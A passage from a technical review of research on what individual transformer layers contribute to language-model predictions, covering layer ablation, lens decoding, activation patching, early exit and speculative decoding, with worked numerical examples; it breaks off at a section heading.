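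Removing layers can also reduce how much a model gains from thinking longer. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed one to three layers from two reasoning models and let them think for 512 to 8,192 tokens. Qwen3-8B still generally improved with more tokens after losing one layer, but after losing two or three it scored much lower and gained little from thinking longer. The other model, s1.1-7B, was already badly damaged after losing one.

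The damaged s1.1-7B often got stuck in loops, such as repeating that 17 divides a certain number until it ran out of space. In a loop, one error makes the next more likely, so the assumption of independent errors fails. Nepal and colleagues describe a different kind of failure, fluent solutions with miscalculations, which may have a different cause.

How a model generates text doesn't by itself predict how much accuracy it loses when layers are skipped. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) tests both ordinary models, which write from left to right, and diffusion models, which fill in a text over several passes. With four layers skipped, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B kept 94% of its original GSM8K accuracy, while the ordinary model Qwen2.5-7B kept 42%. But another diffusion model, Dream-7B-Instruct, kept only 18%, so a model can be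 fragile without writing from left to right.

A more direct test would give the ablated model a correct solution up to a certain point and have it predict only the next token. Repeating this throughout the solution would prevent errors from accumulating and show whether the model gets worse at predicting numbers, choosing the next step or predicting ordinary words.

### Newer and larger models

Nepal and colleagues and Song and colleagues found critical layers in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that wrote out their solutions. Newer experiments support some of these findings but don't repeat the test on a much larger model. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) covers two models that combine attention with other ways of carrying information forward. Removing whole groups of components reduced GSM8K accuracy to 0% in nearly every case, while scores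 on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, usually fell by less than 6%. Accuracy again fell more in mathematics, but we can't tell which components matter most when removing almost any group reduces the score to zero.

In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) skipped one layer at a time in models as large as Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B and measured how much each skip raised the loss on ten tasks. The first layer accounted for about 60% of the total effect in both models, which agrees with Song and colleagues' results under likelihood scoring.

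By this measure, mathematics and reading depend on nearly the same layers in Qwen3-32B. The eight most important layers for the mathematics test GSM8K were 0, 1, 6, 48, 50, 52, 60 and 61, and seven of them were also among the top eight for SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension. However, a loss averaged over many tokens can hide severe damage to a few numbers, so a layer like Qwen2.5-7B's layer 23 might not stand out.

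## Do the later layers work out the answer or only refine it?

Song and colleagues found that deleting the deeper layers spoiled written solutions, and concluded that reasoning depends on those layers. Csordás and colleagues argue that the second half of a language model mainly refines a prediction, using information that the first half has already gathered. These views conflict less than they seem to, because "refine" can mean two things. Strictly, a layer refines an answer if it changes the probabilities but not the top answer. Csordás and colleagues use the word more loosely, for small adjustments to the output that later computation does not build on. A layer that makes only such adjustments can still determine whether the answer is right.

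### How much the second half adds

Csordás and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and for most tests they used ten random problems from GSM8K. They began by comparing the length of each layer's contribution with the length of the stream it joins:

relative size = ‖a + m‖ / ‖h‖

The ratio is fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply around the middle and rises again in the last few layers. The drop is steepest for attention.

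Some decline in the size of each layer's output relative to the residual stream is expected. The stream vector gets longer as layers add to it, but a layer's output does not automatically grow with it, because each layer works on a normalised copy of its input. Training could compensate by giving late layers larger weights, though most training recipes penalise large weights.

A small ratio also understates what a late layer can do to an answer. The sum for Lima's lead over Cusco divides every product w·c by the same number, the size of the final stream. A contribution from layer 70 therefore adds as much to the lead as one from layer 5 if both have the same length and point equally far towards Lima, even though the one from layer 70 is much smaller relative to the stream it is added to.

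The second measure is the cosine similarity between a layer's contribution and the residual stream. A value near zero suggests that the layer adds something new, a negative value suggests that it erases some of what is already there, and a positive value suggests that it strengthens what is already there. In Llama 3.1 70B, the values are mostly negative for much of the first half and turn positive at the middle, about where the relative size of the contributions drops.

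This is weak evidence about how the layers affect the answer, even though it looks like a change from reworking the state to strengthening it. The final normalisation divides out the stream's length, so a contribution pointing exactly along the stream would leave the decoded prediction unchanged. Any change a layer makes to the prediction comes from the part of its contribution perpendicular to the stream, and the cosine does not show which direction that part points.

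### Current and future tokens

A stronger test is to skip a layer and see what changes. Csordás and colleagues ran each text twice, the second time without layer s, and compared what every later layer l added in the two runs:

change(s, l) = ‖c_l − c̄_l‖ / ‖c_l‖

Here c_l is layer l's contribution in the normal run, and c̄_l is its contribution without layer s. The result is 0 if layer l adds exactly what it did before, and 1 if the change is as large as the original contribution. The researchers also measured the distance between the two sets of output probabilities, ‖y − ȳ‖. Because some layers may matter only rarely, they kept the largest value over all tokens and problems instead of the average.

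When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the first half of the model, the contributions of later layers changed a great deal. Skipping a layer in the second half changed those contributions little, yet it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. They conclude that the late layers are important to the prediction but operate mostly independently of one another.

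The second half therefore behaves somewhat like the four-layer model, where a layer could be essential even though no other layer responded when it was deleted.

In a variant of the test, the researchers skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. The skip can affect those tokens only through higher layers attending to the altered states. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had hardly any effect on the later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. So the late layers do not seem to store partial results for later tokens to use.

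Some of this follows from the design of a transformer, since a layer near the top has few layers above it that could use its output. But that alone would produce a gradual decline with depth, and the researchers found a marked difference between the model's two halves.

The variant test also used text that was fixed in advance. When a model generates its own text, a late layer can change the token being written, such as a number that the rest of a calculation uses, and so affect every later token. The test excludes this effect, so its result does not show that a model could write a solution without its late layers.

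The results for the current token have a similar limitation, because the distance ‖y − ȳ‖, like the KL divergence, can be large when the answer stays the same and small when it changes. The researchers also kept only the maximum distance across all tokens in ten solutions, so one badly affected token is enough to make a layer look important. Their finding is good evidence that late layers matter for at least some tokens, but it does not show how many answers depend on them.

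### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps within a single pass, the later steps should happen in later layers. To name the capital of the country where the Colosseum stands, it would first identify Italy and then, in later layers, find Rome. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) makes the related argument that depth helps a model learn from examples in a prompt only if what one layer extracts changes what the next should extract. Otherwise a shallow model could extract everything at once.

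To test this, Csordás and colleagues summarised each model's use of its layers in a depth score. If e_l is the importance of layer l, the score is the average layer number weighted by importance:

d = (1·e_1 + 2·e_2 + … + L·e_L) / (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_L)

In a four-layer model, the score is 2 if the layers' importances are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and 2.5 if all four layers matter equally. The researchers computed the score for 20 random problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and for 20 questions at each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain several facts together. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of steps.

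They also replaced the state at one position after a given layer with an uninformative average, to see how far into the model later computation still depended on it. In a simple arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model. Tokens from later steps of the calculation did not stay important into later layers than those from earlier steps.

However, the depth score measures a layer's importance by its effect on future tokens, where late layers have little influence. If late layers did more to choose the current token on harder problems, the score would barely change. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that models build longer chains of reusable partial results for harder problems, but not against the idea that late layers do extra work when the current token is hard to choose.

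Not all models follow the same pattern. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work separately, and information from earlier tokens began to come together only around layer 40 of 64, with a single layer moving most of it.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tested whether difficulty affects where the useful layers end, using three rules to find that point. The first rule picks the layer where contributions switch from erasing to strengthening. The other two use the logit lens. One picks the layer where the divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and the other picks the first layer where the overlap between the decoded and final top five tokens exceeds 0.3. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B on common-sense questions, school mathematics and competition mathematics, as a share of the model's 64 layers.

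| Rule | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions turn to strengthening | 69% | 73% | 73% |
| Divergence halves | 95% | 91% | 94% |
| Top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 | 97% | 94% | 95% |

The values vary little across each row, which supports the conclusion that harder tasks don't use more of the model. Hu and colleagues also found no clear increase in models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They suggest that such models reason better because they write more, not because they compute more per token.

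However, the useful layers end at about 70% of the depth by the first rule but continue almost to the top by the other two. If the decoded prediction is still far from its final form after 90% of the layers, it is hard to say that the second half makes only minor refinements. The logit lens may partly explain this, since it decodes some Qwen models poorly until the last layers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are unstable. In one distilled model with 28 layers, the halving rule gave layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME.

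### Gathering the options and choosing one

On multiple-choice questions, much can remain undecided when a prediction already looks nearly final. Gupta and colleagues gave their four models such tasks after four worked examples and used the tuned lens to track the ranks of the permitted answers, which were the letters A to D on MMLU and "positive" and "negative" on a sentiment task.

In Pythia-6.9B, the permitted answers usually rose to the top ranks within the first half of the model, and later layers reordered them. On MMLU, the leading letter kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer, regardless of the model's final answer.

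Measures of how close a prediction is to its final form mostly register the gathering of options and hardly register the choice. Take a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that ends up giving B a probability of 90%, and imagine that it passes through these stages:

| Stage | Probability of B | Probability of A, C and D | KL divergence from final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens equally likely | 0.002% | 0.002% each | 10.4 nats |
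| Options gathered | 25% | 25% each | 0.95 nats |
| Final output | 90% | 3.3% each | 0 |

Gathering the options removes more than 90% of the divergence, and all four letters are among the top five tokens by then, but the model has not yet favoured any of them. Choosing between them removes the last nat, and that choice determines whether the answer is right. Csordás and colleagues used divergence and top-five overlap to support their claim that the second half of the model refines the answer, but neither kind of measure can distinguish a small adjustment from a decisive choice.

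Gupta and colleagues used activation patching as well as the lens. They copied the model's state at the final position of a sentiment question into the same layer and position while the model processed an MMLU question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters, but when they patched a layer beyond a transition near the middle, it answered "positive" or "negative".

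The patch leaves the rest of the MMLU prompt in place, so layers above it can still read that prompt through attention. When the patch is applied early in the model, those layers evidently do so and recover the right set of options. When it is applied later, they no longer replace the set already present at the final position. This is causal evidence, obtained without a lens, of when the model fixes the set of permitted answers.

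The patching result is weaker evidence for when the model picks the correct answer, because the researchers recorded which task the answer belonged to, not whether it was correct. If the model outputs "positive" after a late patch, the later layers may have chosen that word, or the copied state may already have contained the choice. Patching between two MMLU questions, one with the answer A and the other with the answer C, would help distinguish these cases. If a patch just after the transition still produced the answer to the question in the prompt, the later layers must have chosen it.

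The tuned lens predicted the transition well in three of the four models but not in Llama3-8B, where words outside the permitted set, such as "neutral" on the sentiment task, stayed near the top for many layers. The permitted answers count as gathered only when they all occupy the top ranks, so the gathering seems to finish much later in this model than it does in the patching test.

### What the late layers still need to read

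A late layer might also work out an answer from information that has already arrived at the current position. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested up to which layer a model needs the states of earlier tokens. They manipulated those states while leaving the current token's own layers running.

In one test, the researchers froze the earlier tokens at a layer k, so that all higher layers read the states from layer k instead of updated ones. When they froze the upper half of the layers this way, the 32-layer models Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B did about as well as usual on 194 questions about capital cities. This test, which measures the accuracy of answers rather than changes in internal states, agrees with the finding that late layers matter little for future tokens.

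Replacing the states at earlier positions with random vectors is a harsher test, and on the capitals it did little harm only in about the top 30% of layers. The researchers also swapped the state of "Italy" for the state of "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the swap came before a fairly sharp point about two thirds of the way up the layers. When it came later, they answered "Rome", so the final position must by then have contained the information the model needed about the country.

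The final position need not have held the name Rome by the time it stopped taking in information from the question. Its late layers ran normally in every one of these tests, and their MLPs might have turned "capital of Italy" into "Rome" afterward. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe the second phase as consolidating information, which is consistent with this possibility. Their experiments show when the models stop taking in information from the question, but not when they finish working out the answer.

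The boundary also depends on the task and the model. When Mistral-7B had to find an answer in a paragraph, it needed updated states until layer 30 of 32. On sums of single-digit numbers, Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, tolerated frozen states from layer 16 onward, but it tolerated random vectors only in about the top 10% of layers.

When the researchers removed all attention from the upper layers, Llemma's accuracy on the sums fell to chance, whichever layer they started from. They suggest that arithmetic may need attention throughout the model, since every token affects the result. Another explanation seems at least as likely: removing attention also removes whatever it adds regardless of the numbers, and that loss might be enough to make a one-digit answer wrong. Mamidanna and colleagues' experiment left the attention output in place, and Llama-3-8B needed to read the numbers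 in only two layers.

### When depth does follow difficulty

Averages over long solutions could hide a small effect of difficulty, because most tokens in a solution are easy even when the problem is hard. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, avoided this by using short stories about family relations, with two to ten steps each. In a two-step story, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model must complete a sentence stating how Elizabeth is related to Michael. The answer is always a single token from a list of 14 relations.

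The researchers applied the logit lens to pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every story length. In several of the larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. They call this limited evidence, and it is, because many of the models did badly on the task overall.

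They also changed one relation in a story and patched the original state back in, layer by layer, to trace where the information went. In longer stories, information about a relation generally spread from the word naming it to later tokens at an earlier layer, so the models used more layers to combine relations. The models may therefore use more depth on longer stories partly by starting to combine relations sooner, which a measure of how late the answer appears would miss.

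The effect became clearer when Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When they retrained all the weights, accuracy on longer stories rose at later layers, especially in the bigger models. But these models lost their general ability to produce language and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 steps, which were longer than any in training. When they trained only small additions to the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled the longer stories. These models also used more layers to combine relations in harder stories, but the answer did not become readable at a later layer.

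Csordás and colleagues similarly found that small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for deeper calculations, though they inspected only a handful of examples by hand. When they further trained a pretrained Llama model on the same kind of data, little changed except at the last one or two tokens before the answer. Transformers can evidently learn to use more layers for harder problems, but pretraining on general text seems to encourage this only weakly.

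On the family stories, the last layers of Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning replaced many right answers with wrong ones, which is more than refinement in the strict sense. At intermediate layers, the lens decoded the right relation for up to half of the ten-step stories. At the final layer, accuracy was 10%, and the top token was often a blank to be filled in. Curth and colleagues think this is partly because the model's later training prepared it for a different prompt format.

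### Training models to use their late layers

How a model is trained can also change what its later layers do. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, studied models that grow during training. Training starts with a shallow model, and at intervals the researchers insert a block of four new layers in the middle. Each new layer is a copy of an existing one, and the copies diverge as training continues. An existing method, MIDAS, copies the middle block, while their variant, LIDAS, copies the layers around the exact centre.

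They compared both grown models with a conventionally trained model of the same size, 1.7 billion parameters in 24 layers. They used the tuned lens to decode an answer after every layer on exercises that require tracking the values of variables. The conventional model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores, most clearly on mathematics.

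They also did better on reasoning tasks, with almost no difference in how well they predicted text or recalled facts. The table also includes LN-Scaling, which is meant to make deeper layers more useful by scaling down their normalised input.

| Model | Loss on new text | Factual questions | Word problems | Reasoning exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1.96 | 18.6 | 13.8 | 34.8 |
| LN-Scaling | 1.97 | 18.6 | 11.0 | 44.4 |
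| MIDAS | 1.97 | 18.5 | 16.1 | 40.9 |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 19.1 | 18.6 | 47.3 |

Growth changes both where a model computes and how well it reasons, but the experiments do not establish that one causes the other. Kapl and colleagues connect the grown models' better reasoning to their late layers doing more, though two of their own results complicate that explanation. The LN-Scaling model had a lower depth score than the conventional one and reached its best accuracy at an earlier layer, yet it scored almost ten points higher on the reasoning exercises. And after further training on mathematical web pages, the grown models' advantage on word problems shrank to about one point.

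Still, the grown models show that the late plateau is not inherent in transformers. A conclusion about the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B may not hold for a model with the same design but a different training history.

The plateau also appears in protein models, which predict amino acids instead of words. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) repeated the layer-skipping tests on seven families of these models. Many of the models have no future tokens because they fill in hidden positions anywhere in a sequence. For these, the researchers skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at others. Skipping late layers generally had little effect on the other positions, and in several families this pattern was stronger in larger models. In the ESM3 family, however, the layers with the weakest effects were mostly the early ones.

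Siji and colleagues infer that late layers mainly adjust confidence and rarely change the predicted amino acid, but one of their own measurements suggests otherwise. In the larger versions of ESM2, a widely used model family, the share of positions where the decoded top choice matched the final one rose most in the last layers, which means the top choice changed at many positions there. What late layers compute at a position may therefore have little influence on other positions and still determine the prediction at that position.

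Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, locate the main computation in the middle layers rather than the first half. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, which they tested on ten GSM8K problems. They skipped each layer, first throughout the run and then only while the model processed the question. In two further tests, they subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer to isolate the later layer's direct dependence on the earlier one. In all four tests, interventions on the middle layers tended to change later layers the most.

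They also trained classifiers on what each layer adds, using word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat", and tested them on the same patterns made with different words. The classifiers worked best on contributions from the middle layers, which suggests that these layers represent the pattern separately from the words. But like the depth score, the four interventions measure how much later layers change, and the last layer has no later layers to affect, so the interventions can identify layers that others build on but not layers that make the final choice.

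### Checking one answer at a time

A late layer only refines an answer if deleting the layer changes the probabilities but not which answer the model chooses. If the deletion turns a right answer into a wrong one, the layer is essential for that answer, even if it changed the residual stream only slightly and deleting it affected few later layers.

In the four-layer model, layers 3 and 4 refine the answer to prompt A. Deleting layer 3 lowers the probability of the right answer from 92% to 82%, but that answer is still the most likely. Layer 3 might be essential on a prompt where the right answer has a smaller lead.

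To apply the criterion to a real model, an experimenter records the model's choice on each question with and without the layer, taking the same precautions about near ties and replacement values as in any other ablation.

When the answer is a written solution, the altered model should be tested on text it generates itself, as well as on predicting each next token of a fixed, correct text. Replacing "so" with "therefore" counts as an error in the next-token test but may leave the final answer right.

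Average accuracy can replace checking each answer only in special cases. Song and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on looking up the value for a given key, scoring the permitted answers by their probability. Deleting one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, but deleting any single later layer left it almost perfect. The full model made so few mistakes that a deletion could have corrected hardly any, so few correct answers can have been lost, and no later layer was essential by itself for more than a few answers. On HellaSwag, deleting a middle or late layer also left average accuracy nearly unchanged and sometimes raised it slightly. But the full model makes many mistakes on that test, so corrected answers could offset lost ones.

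## Once an answer has settled, can the remaining layers be skipped?

Early exit produces a token from the state after some layer k without running the layers above it. If the model's own final normalisation and unembedding decode that state, this is the same as skipping every layer after k at that position. Early exit therefore tests sufficiency, because a correct output after layer k shows that the first k layers were enough for that token.

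A later layer can be essential in the full run even when an early exit gives the right answer. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 after layer 2, layer 3 subtracts 5 and layer 4 adds 2. Exiting after layer 2 gives the right answer, and so does the full run, with a lead of 1. But deleting only layer 4 leaves a lead of −1, so the model answers wrongly. Layer 4 is essential because it offsets part of what layer 3 subtracts, and an early exit skips both layers.

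Something similar may happen in real models. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) decoded the predictions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after each of its 32 layers while it completed a Python function. For one token, "range" was the top prediction as early as layer 7, lost first place between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it. Stopping in that interval would have produced a different token from stopping shortly before it or running all the layers.

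### Stopping without hindsight

The settling depth can't be used to decide when to stop, because finding it requires comparing each layer's prediction with the final one, which is available only after every layer has run. A usable stopping rule has to be based on an estimate, made from the layers run so far, of whether the prediction will still change.

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) compares three signals for deciding when to skip the remaining layers. The first is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. The second is the cosine similarity between one layer's state and the next, which measures how stable the state is. The third is the output of a small classifier trained to predict whether the current top token matches the final one. The model stops at the first layer where the chosen signal reaches a threshold.

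Any such rule can make two kinds of mistake. Suppose a ten-layer model may stop after layer 6 if its top token has a probability of at least 80%:

| Prompt | Top token after layer 6 | Top token after layer 10 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "As a matter of" | "fact", 95% | "fact" | Rightly stopped |
| "The capital of Australia is" | "Sydney", 85% | "Canberra" | Wrongly stopped |
| "The capital of Peru is" | "Lima", 55% | "Lima" | Needlessly continued |

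Raising the threshold to 90% would prevent the mistake about Australia, but it would also send more tokens through layers they don't need. No threshold could fix both mistakes, because any threshold low enough to stop at "Lima" would also stop at "Sydney".

Schuster and colleagues estimated how many layers a perfect stopping rule could skip. They used T5 to summarise news articles. Its encoder reads the article, and its eight-layer decoder writes the summary. Already knowing the final layer's top token, they stopped each token at the first decoder layer whose top token matched it. The model used an average of 1.53 decoder layers per token. Its summaries had a ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, of 38.24, compared with 38.32 for the full model.

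The practical rules needed many more layers. When Schuster and colleagues set a strict limit on how far the summaries could differ from the full model's, the rule based on the probability gap used 5.73 layers per token, the classifier used 7.16, and the rule based on the similarity of states used all eight. The strict limit accounts for some of the difference, since the probability gap rule used 2.62 layers with a looser one. But probably no rule could achieve the full saving found in the hindsight test. Some early matches are accidental, as when an early layer predicts "the" regardless of context, and nothing in the early state distinguishes them from wrong guesses.

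The figure of 1.53 layers is also weak evidence about ordinary language models, because the encoder always ran in full and the article had already passed through many layers before the decoder started. Schuster and colleagues had also trained the model to predict the next token from every decoder layer. In the Llama model that Elhoushi and colleagues examined, which had no such training, a token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average, though this average comes from a single prompt. Even a rule that always stopped at the right layer would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. The model needed all 32 layers to predict a word that seems easy, the "for" at the start of a loop.

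In their early-exit tests, Gupta and colleagues counted how often the top token decoded with the tuned lens matched the final one. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely for function words and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. In Pythia-6.9B's factual answers, early matches were especially common for the last token of two- and three-token answers.

For ordinary text, these match rates measure agreement with the full model, not correctness. For the factual questions, Gupta and colleagues kept only answers that the full model got right, so a matching token is also correct. The early layers, together with the tuned lens's learned correction, were therefore often enough to predict the later tokens of a correct answer. The results don't show that a rule could have picked the right layer to stop at.

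### States that later tokens need

Exiting early can produce the right token but still make later tokens worse. In each layer, attention reads vectors called keys and values, which the layer computes from the states of earlier tokens and stores in a cache. If one token exits after layer 10 of 32, it has no keys and values in layers 11 to 32. When the next token runs through all 32 layers, attention in layers 11 to 32 has nothing to read for the earlier token.

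Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, describe four ways in which existing systems deal with the gap:

| Method | Treatment of the skipped layers | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing | The system runs them for the earlier token once a later token needs them | Loses much of the saving |
| Copying the state | Each skipped layer computes keys and values from the state at the exit | The keys and values are only approximate |
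| Masking | Attention in those layers ignores the earlier token | Later tokens lose information |
| Ever-earlier exits | No token may exit later than the one before it, so no gap arises | A hard token late in a text can't use more layers than an easy one before it |

Schuster and colleagues used the second method in their hindsight test. Every exit matched the top token of the full stack, so only the copied states could change the text, and they did almost no harm. But when the researchers copied the exit layer's keys and values upwards, instead of computing each skipped layer's own from the copied state, the score fell from 38.24 to 23.02.

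Copied states may do more harm on other tasks. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's freezing test, which resembles this method, lowered Mistral-7B's performance much more when the model had to find an answer in a paragraph than when it answered questions about capitals.

In *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025) measured the combined loss of accuracy from emitting tokens early and using approximate states. They used a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with Elhoushi and colleagues' method, which randomly skips layers during training, later ones more often, and also trains the intermediate layers to predict the next token. About half the tokens exited after layer 15 of 40. Accuracy fell from 26.4% to 21.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 43.0% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Across all their models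 and settings, early exit caused losses of up to 33 points on GSM8K but none on news summaries. Results from summarisation, such as Schuster and colleagues', therefore may not hold for mathematics.

Accuracy fell much more when tokens were made to exit before the rule allowed it. Systems often process many requests together, and some make the whole group exit when most of its tokens are ready. On GSM8K, this forced out 17% of tokens that should have continued, and accuracy fell to 3.2%. On BBH, it forced out 28%, and accuracy fell to 13.2%. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to corrupted context, which could include both wrong tokens and poor states.

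Their figures also suggest that confidence is a poor safeguard once a text has gone wrong. When each request ran by itself, the rule indicated an exit for 51% of tokens on GSM8K. Under majority voting, the share rose to about 74% even though the answers were far worse, possibly because the damaged text became repetitive and therefore easy to predict.

Shen and Zou avoid the gap by running each token through copies of the remaining layers whose weights are compressed to 4 bits. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B used an average of about 3 of its 32 full-precision layers per token and scored 74.4% on GSM8K, compared with 78.2% for the ordinary model. Compressed versions of the other layers still ran for every token, so the result shows that less precise versions are good enough for most tokens, not that those layers are nearly unnecessary.

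The number of layers a token needs can also depend on how much processing earlier tokens received. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that send each token through the same stack of layers several times. When earlier tokens exit early, attention reads their unfinished states. The study instead runs earlier tokens through all four passes and, after further training, lets a new token enter at the last pass. That one pass can be enough for an accurate prediction because attention can read what the earlier passes computed for the previous tokens. The result may not carry over to ordinary transformers, which have different weights in each layer, but it shows that a token that needs few layers of its own may still depend on deep processing of earlier tokens.

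### Drafting with some layers and checking with all

Self-speculative decoding lets engineers skip layers without accepting the resulting mistakes. A shortened version of the model drafts several tokens, and the full model then checks them all at once. The system keeps the drafted tokens up to the first mismatch, which it replaces with the full model's choice. Checking several tokens together takes much less time than generating them one by one. Elhoushi and colleagues drafted with the early layers and checked with the later ones, which made generation 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast, depending on the task.

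*ConfLayers* (Amer, Das and Kurdahi, 2026) skips layers throughout the stack and needs no special training. It decodes a prediction at each layer and skips layers whose predictions are clearly less confident than those of neighbouring layers. It then tests the shortened model on the text being generated and keeps the best selection of layers.

The share of drafted tokens that the full model accepts is a rough estimate of how often the skipped layers would have left the top token unchanged. With 44% of the layers skipped, the acceptance rate was 94% for CodeLLaMa-34B on programming problems and 84% for Qwen2.5-Math-72B on GSM8K. So the skipped layers appear to have changed few of the drafted tokens, even in large models and on tasks where deleting layers does serious damage.

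The estimate can be too high or too low. Amer and colleagues' drafting method takes confidence into account, so the drafts probably contain more easy tokens than the text as a whole. On the other hand, a token that follows a rejected one doesn't count as accepted even if the skipped layers would have made no difference to it. Suppose the short model agrees with the full model on 95% of tokens, independently, and drafts five at a time. The expected acceptance rate is

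(0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ + 0.95⁵) / 5 ≈ 0.86

An acceptance rate of 86% can therefore mean that the skipped layers changed only 5% of the tokens.

A high acceptance rate also doesn't mean that the shortened model could solve the problems by itself. The full model corrects each error before the next draft begins, so errors can't build up. At 95% agreement, the two models would still differ on about ten tokens of a 200-token solution, and one of those might be a number that the rest of the solution depends on. Liu and colleagues set exit thresholds so that 1% or 3% of exited tokens would disagree with the full model, and they note that this doesn't limit how much accuracy the model can lose on a task.

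### When stopping early gives a better answer

Matching the full model's answer is the wrong standard when that answer is incorrect. Sometimes the right answer ranks first at an intermediate layer and later layers replace it with a wrong one, as happens in the last layers of Phi-4-Reasoning on Curth and colleagues' family stories. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2019) described this in image classifiers and called it overthinking.

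In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt found that later layers can make a language model's answers less accurate. They gave models prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels. Predictions decoded from intermediate layers were often more accurate than the final ones, because attention heads in later layers copied the wrong labels. Removing some of those heads reduced the loss of accuracy.

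Knowing that later layers sometimes overturn a right answer isn't enough to decide when to stop. The same layers may correct a wrong answer on another question, and the model's confidence at an intermediate layer may look the same in both cases. Stopping early improves overall accuracy only if the skipped layers would have spoiled more answers than they corrected.

### A separate path for each question

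Early exit can leave out only the last layers. In a 2025 study, an earlier version of their work on skipping and repeating layers, Li and colleagues searched a wider range of changes. For each question, they started from the full stack and tried changes such as skipping up to four neighbouring layers or repeating a block of layers. The search ran 200 simulations per question, rewarding layer sequences that gave the known correct answer and penalising longer ones. It found a shorter sequence that gave the correct answer for more than 75% of the questions the models had already answered correctly, and a sequence of some length that did so for more than 60% of those they had got wrong.

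Part of the second result may be luck. Most ARC science exam questions have four options, so ten independent guesses would include the right one 94% of the time. The pretrained 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 27.8% on the easier ARC set and 20.8% on the harder one, about what guessing would give. With the search, it scored 95.8% and 98.2%. All six models reached the same 95.8% on the easier set, although their original scores ranged from 24.8% to 76.0%. One would expect this if the search often kept changing the model until it happened to choose the right letter.

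Luck is less likely to explain the gains on mathematics problems without answer options, but those results are also hard to interpret. In the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, skipping layers raised accuracy from 10.0% to 44.2% on the easiest problems but only from 12.4% to 13.4% on the hardest. Allowing repeated layers as well raised accuracy on the hardest problems to 47.8%, so most of the gain there depended on repeating layers. The original model also did slightly better on the hardest problems than on the easiest, so some of its errors may have had a cause other than difficulty, such as the format of its answers.

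Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict a path from the question alone. The predicted paths raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average accuracy on five levels of mathematics problems from 32.8% to about 35%. When a problem counted as solved if any of five predicted paths worked, accuracy was 51.2%. But sampling five answers from the unaltered model gave 43.8% by the same standard, so much of the improvement came from having more attempts.

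The predicted paths were not much shorter either. In a Qwen model with 24 layers, they averaged 23.3 layers for the easiest problems and 23.8 for the hardest, counting repeated layers. Short paths may exist for many questions, but the network that predicted the paths rarely found them without access to the answer.

If a shorter path through the layers still produces the answer, the layers on that path are sufficient for it in that order. The original run may have produced the answer differently, though, because skipping a layer changes the input to all the layers after it, and repeating one adds a computation that the original run didn't include.

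A working path also doesn't show that each skipped layer was inessential. On prompt B, the four-layer model answers correctly when layers 2 and 3 are both skipped, but incorrectly when only layer 2 is skipped. A path tests whether a layer was essential only if it omits that layer and changes nothing else, because it is then the same as ordinary layer skipping.

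## Why can deleting a layer that matters have little effect?

A model can still answer correctly after a layer that contributed a lot to the answer is deleted. Later layers may then raise the right answer's score more, or lower it less, than they did before the deletion. Another layer may also have already contributed enough for the model to reach the answer without the deleted layer.

### Direct and total effect

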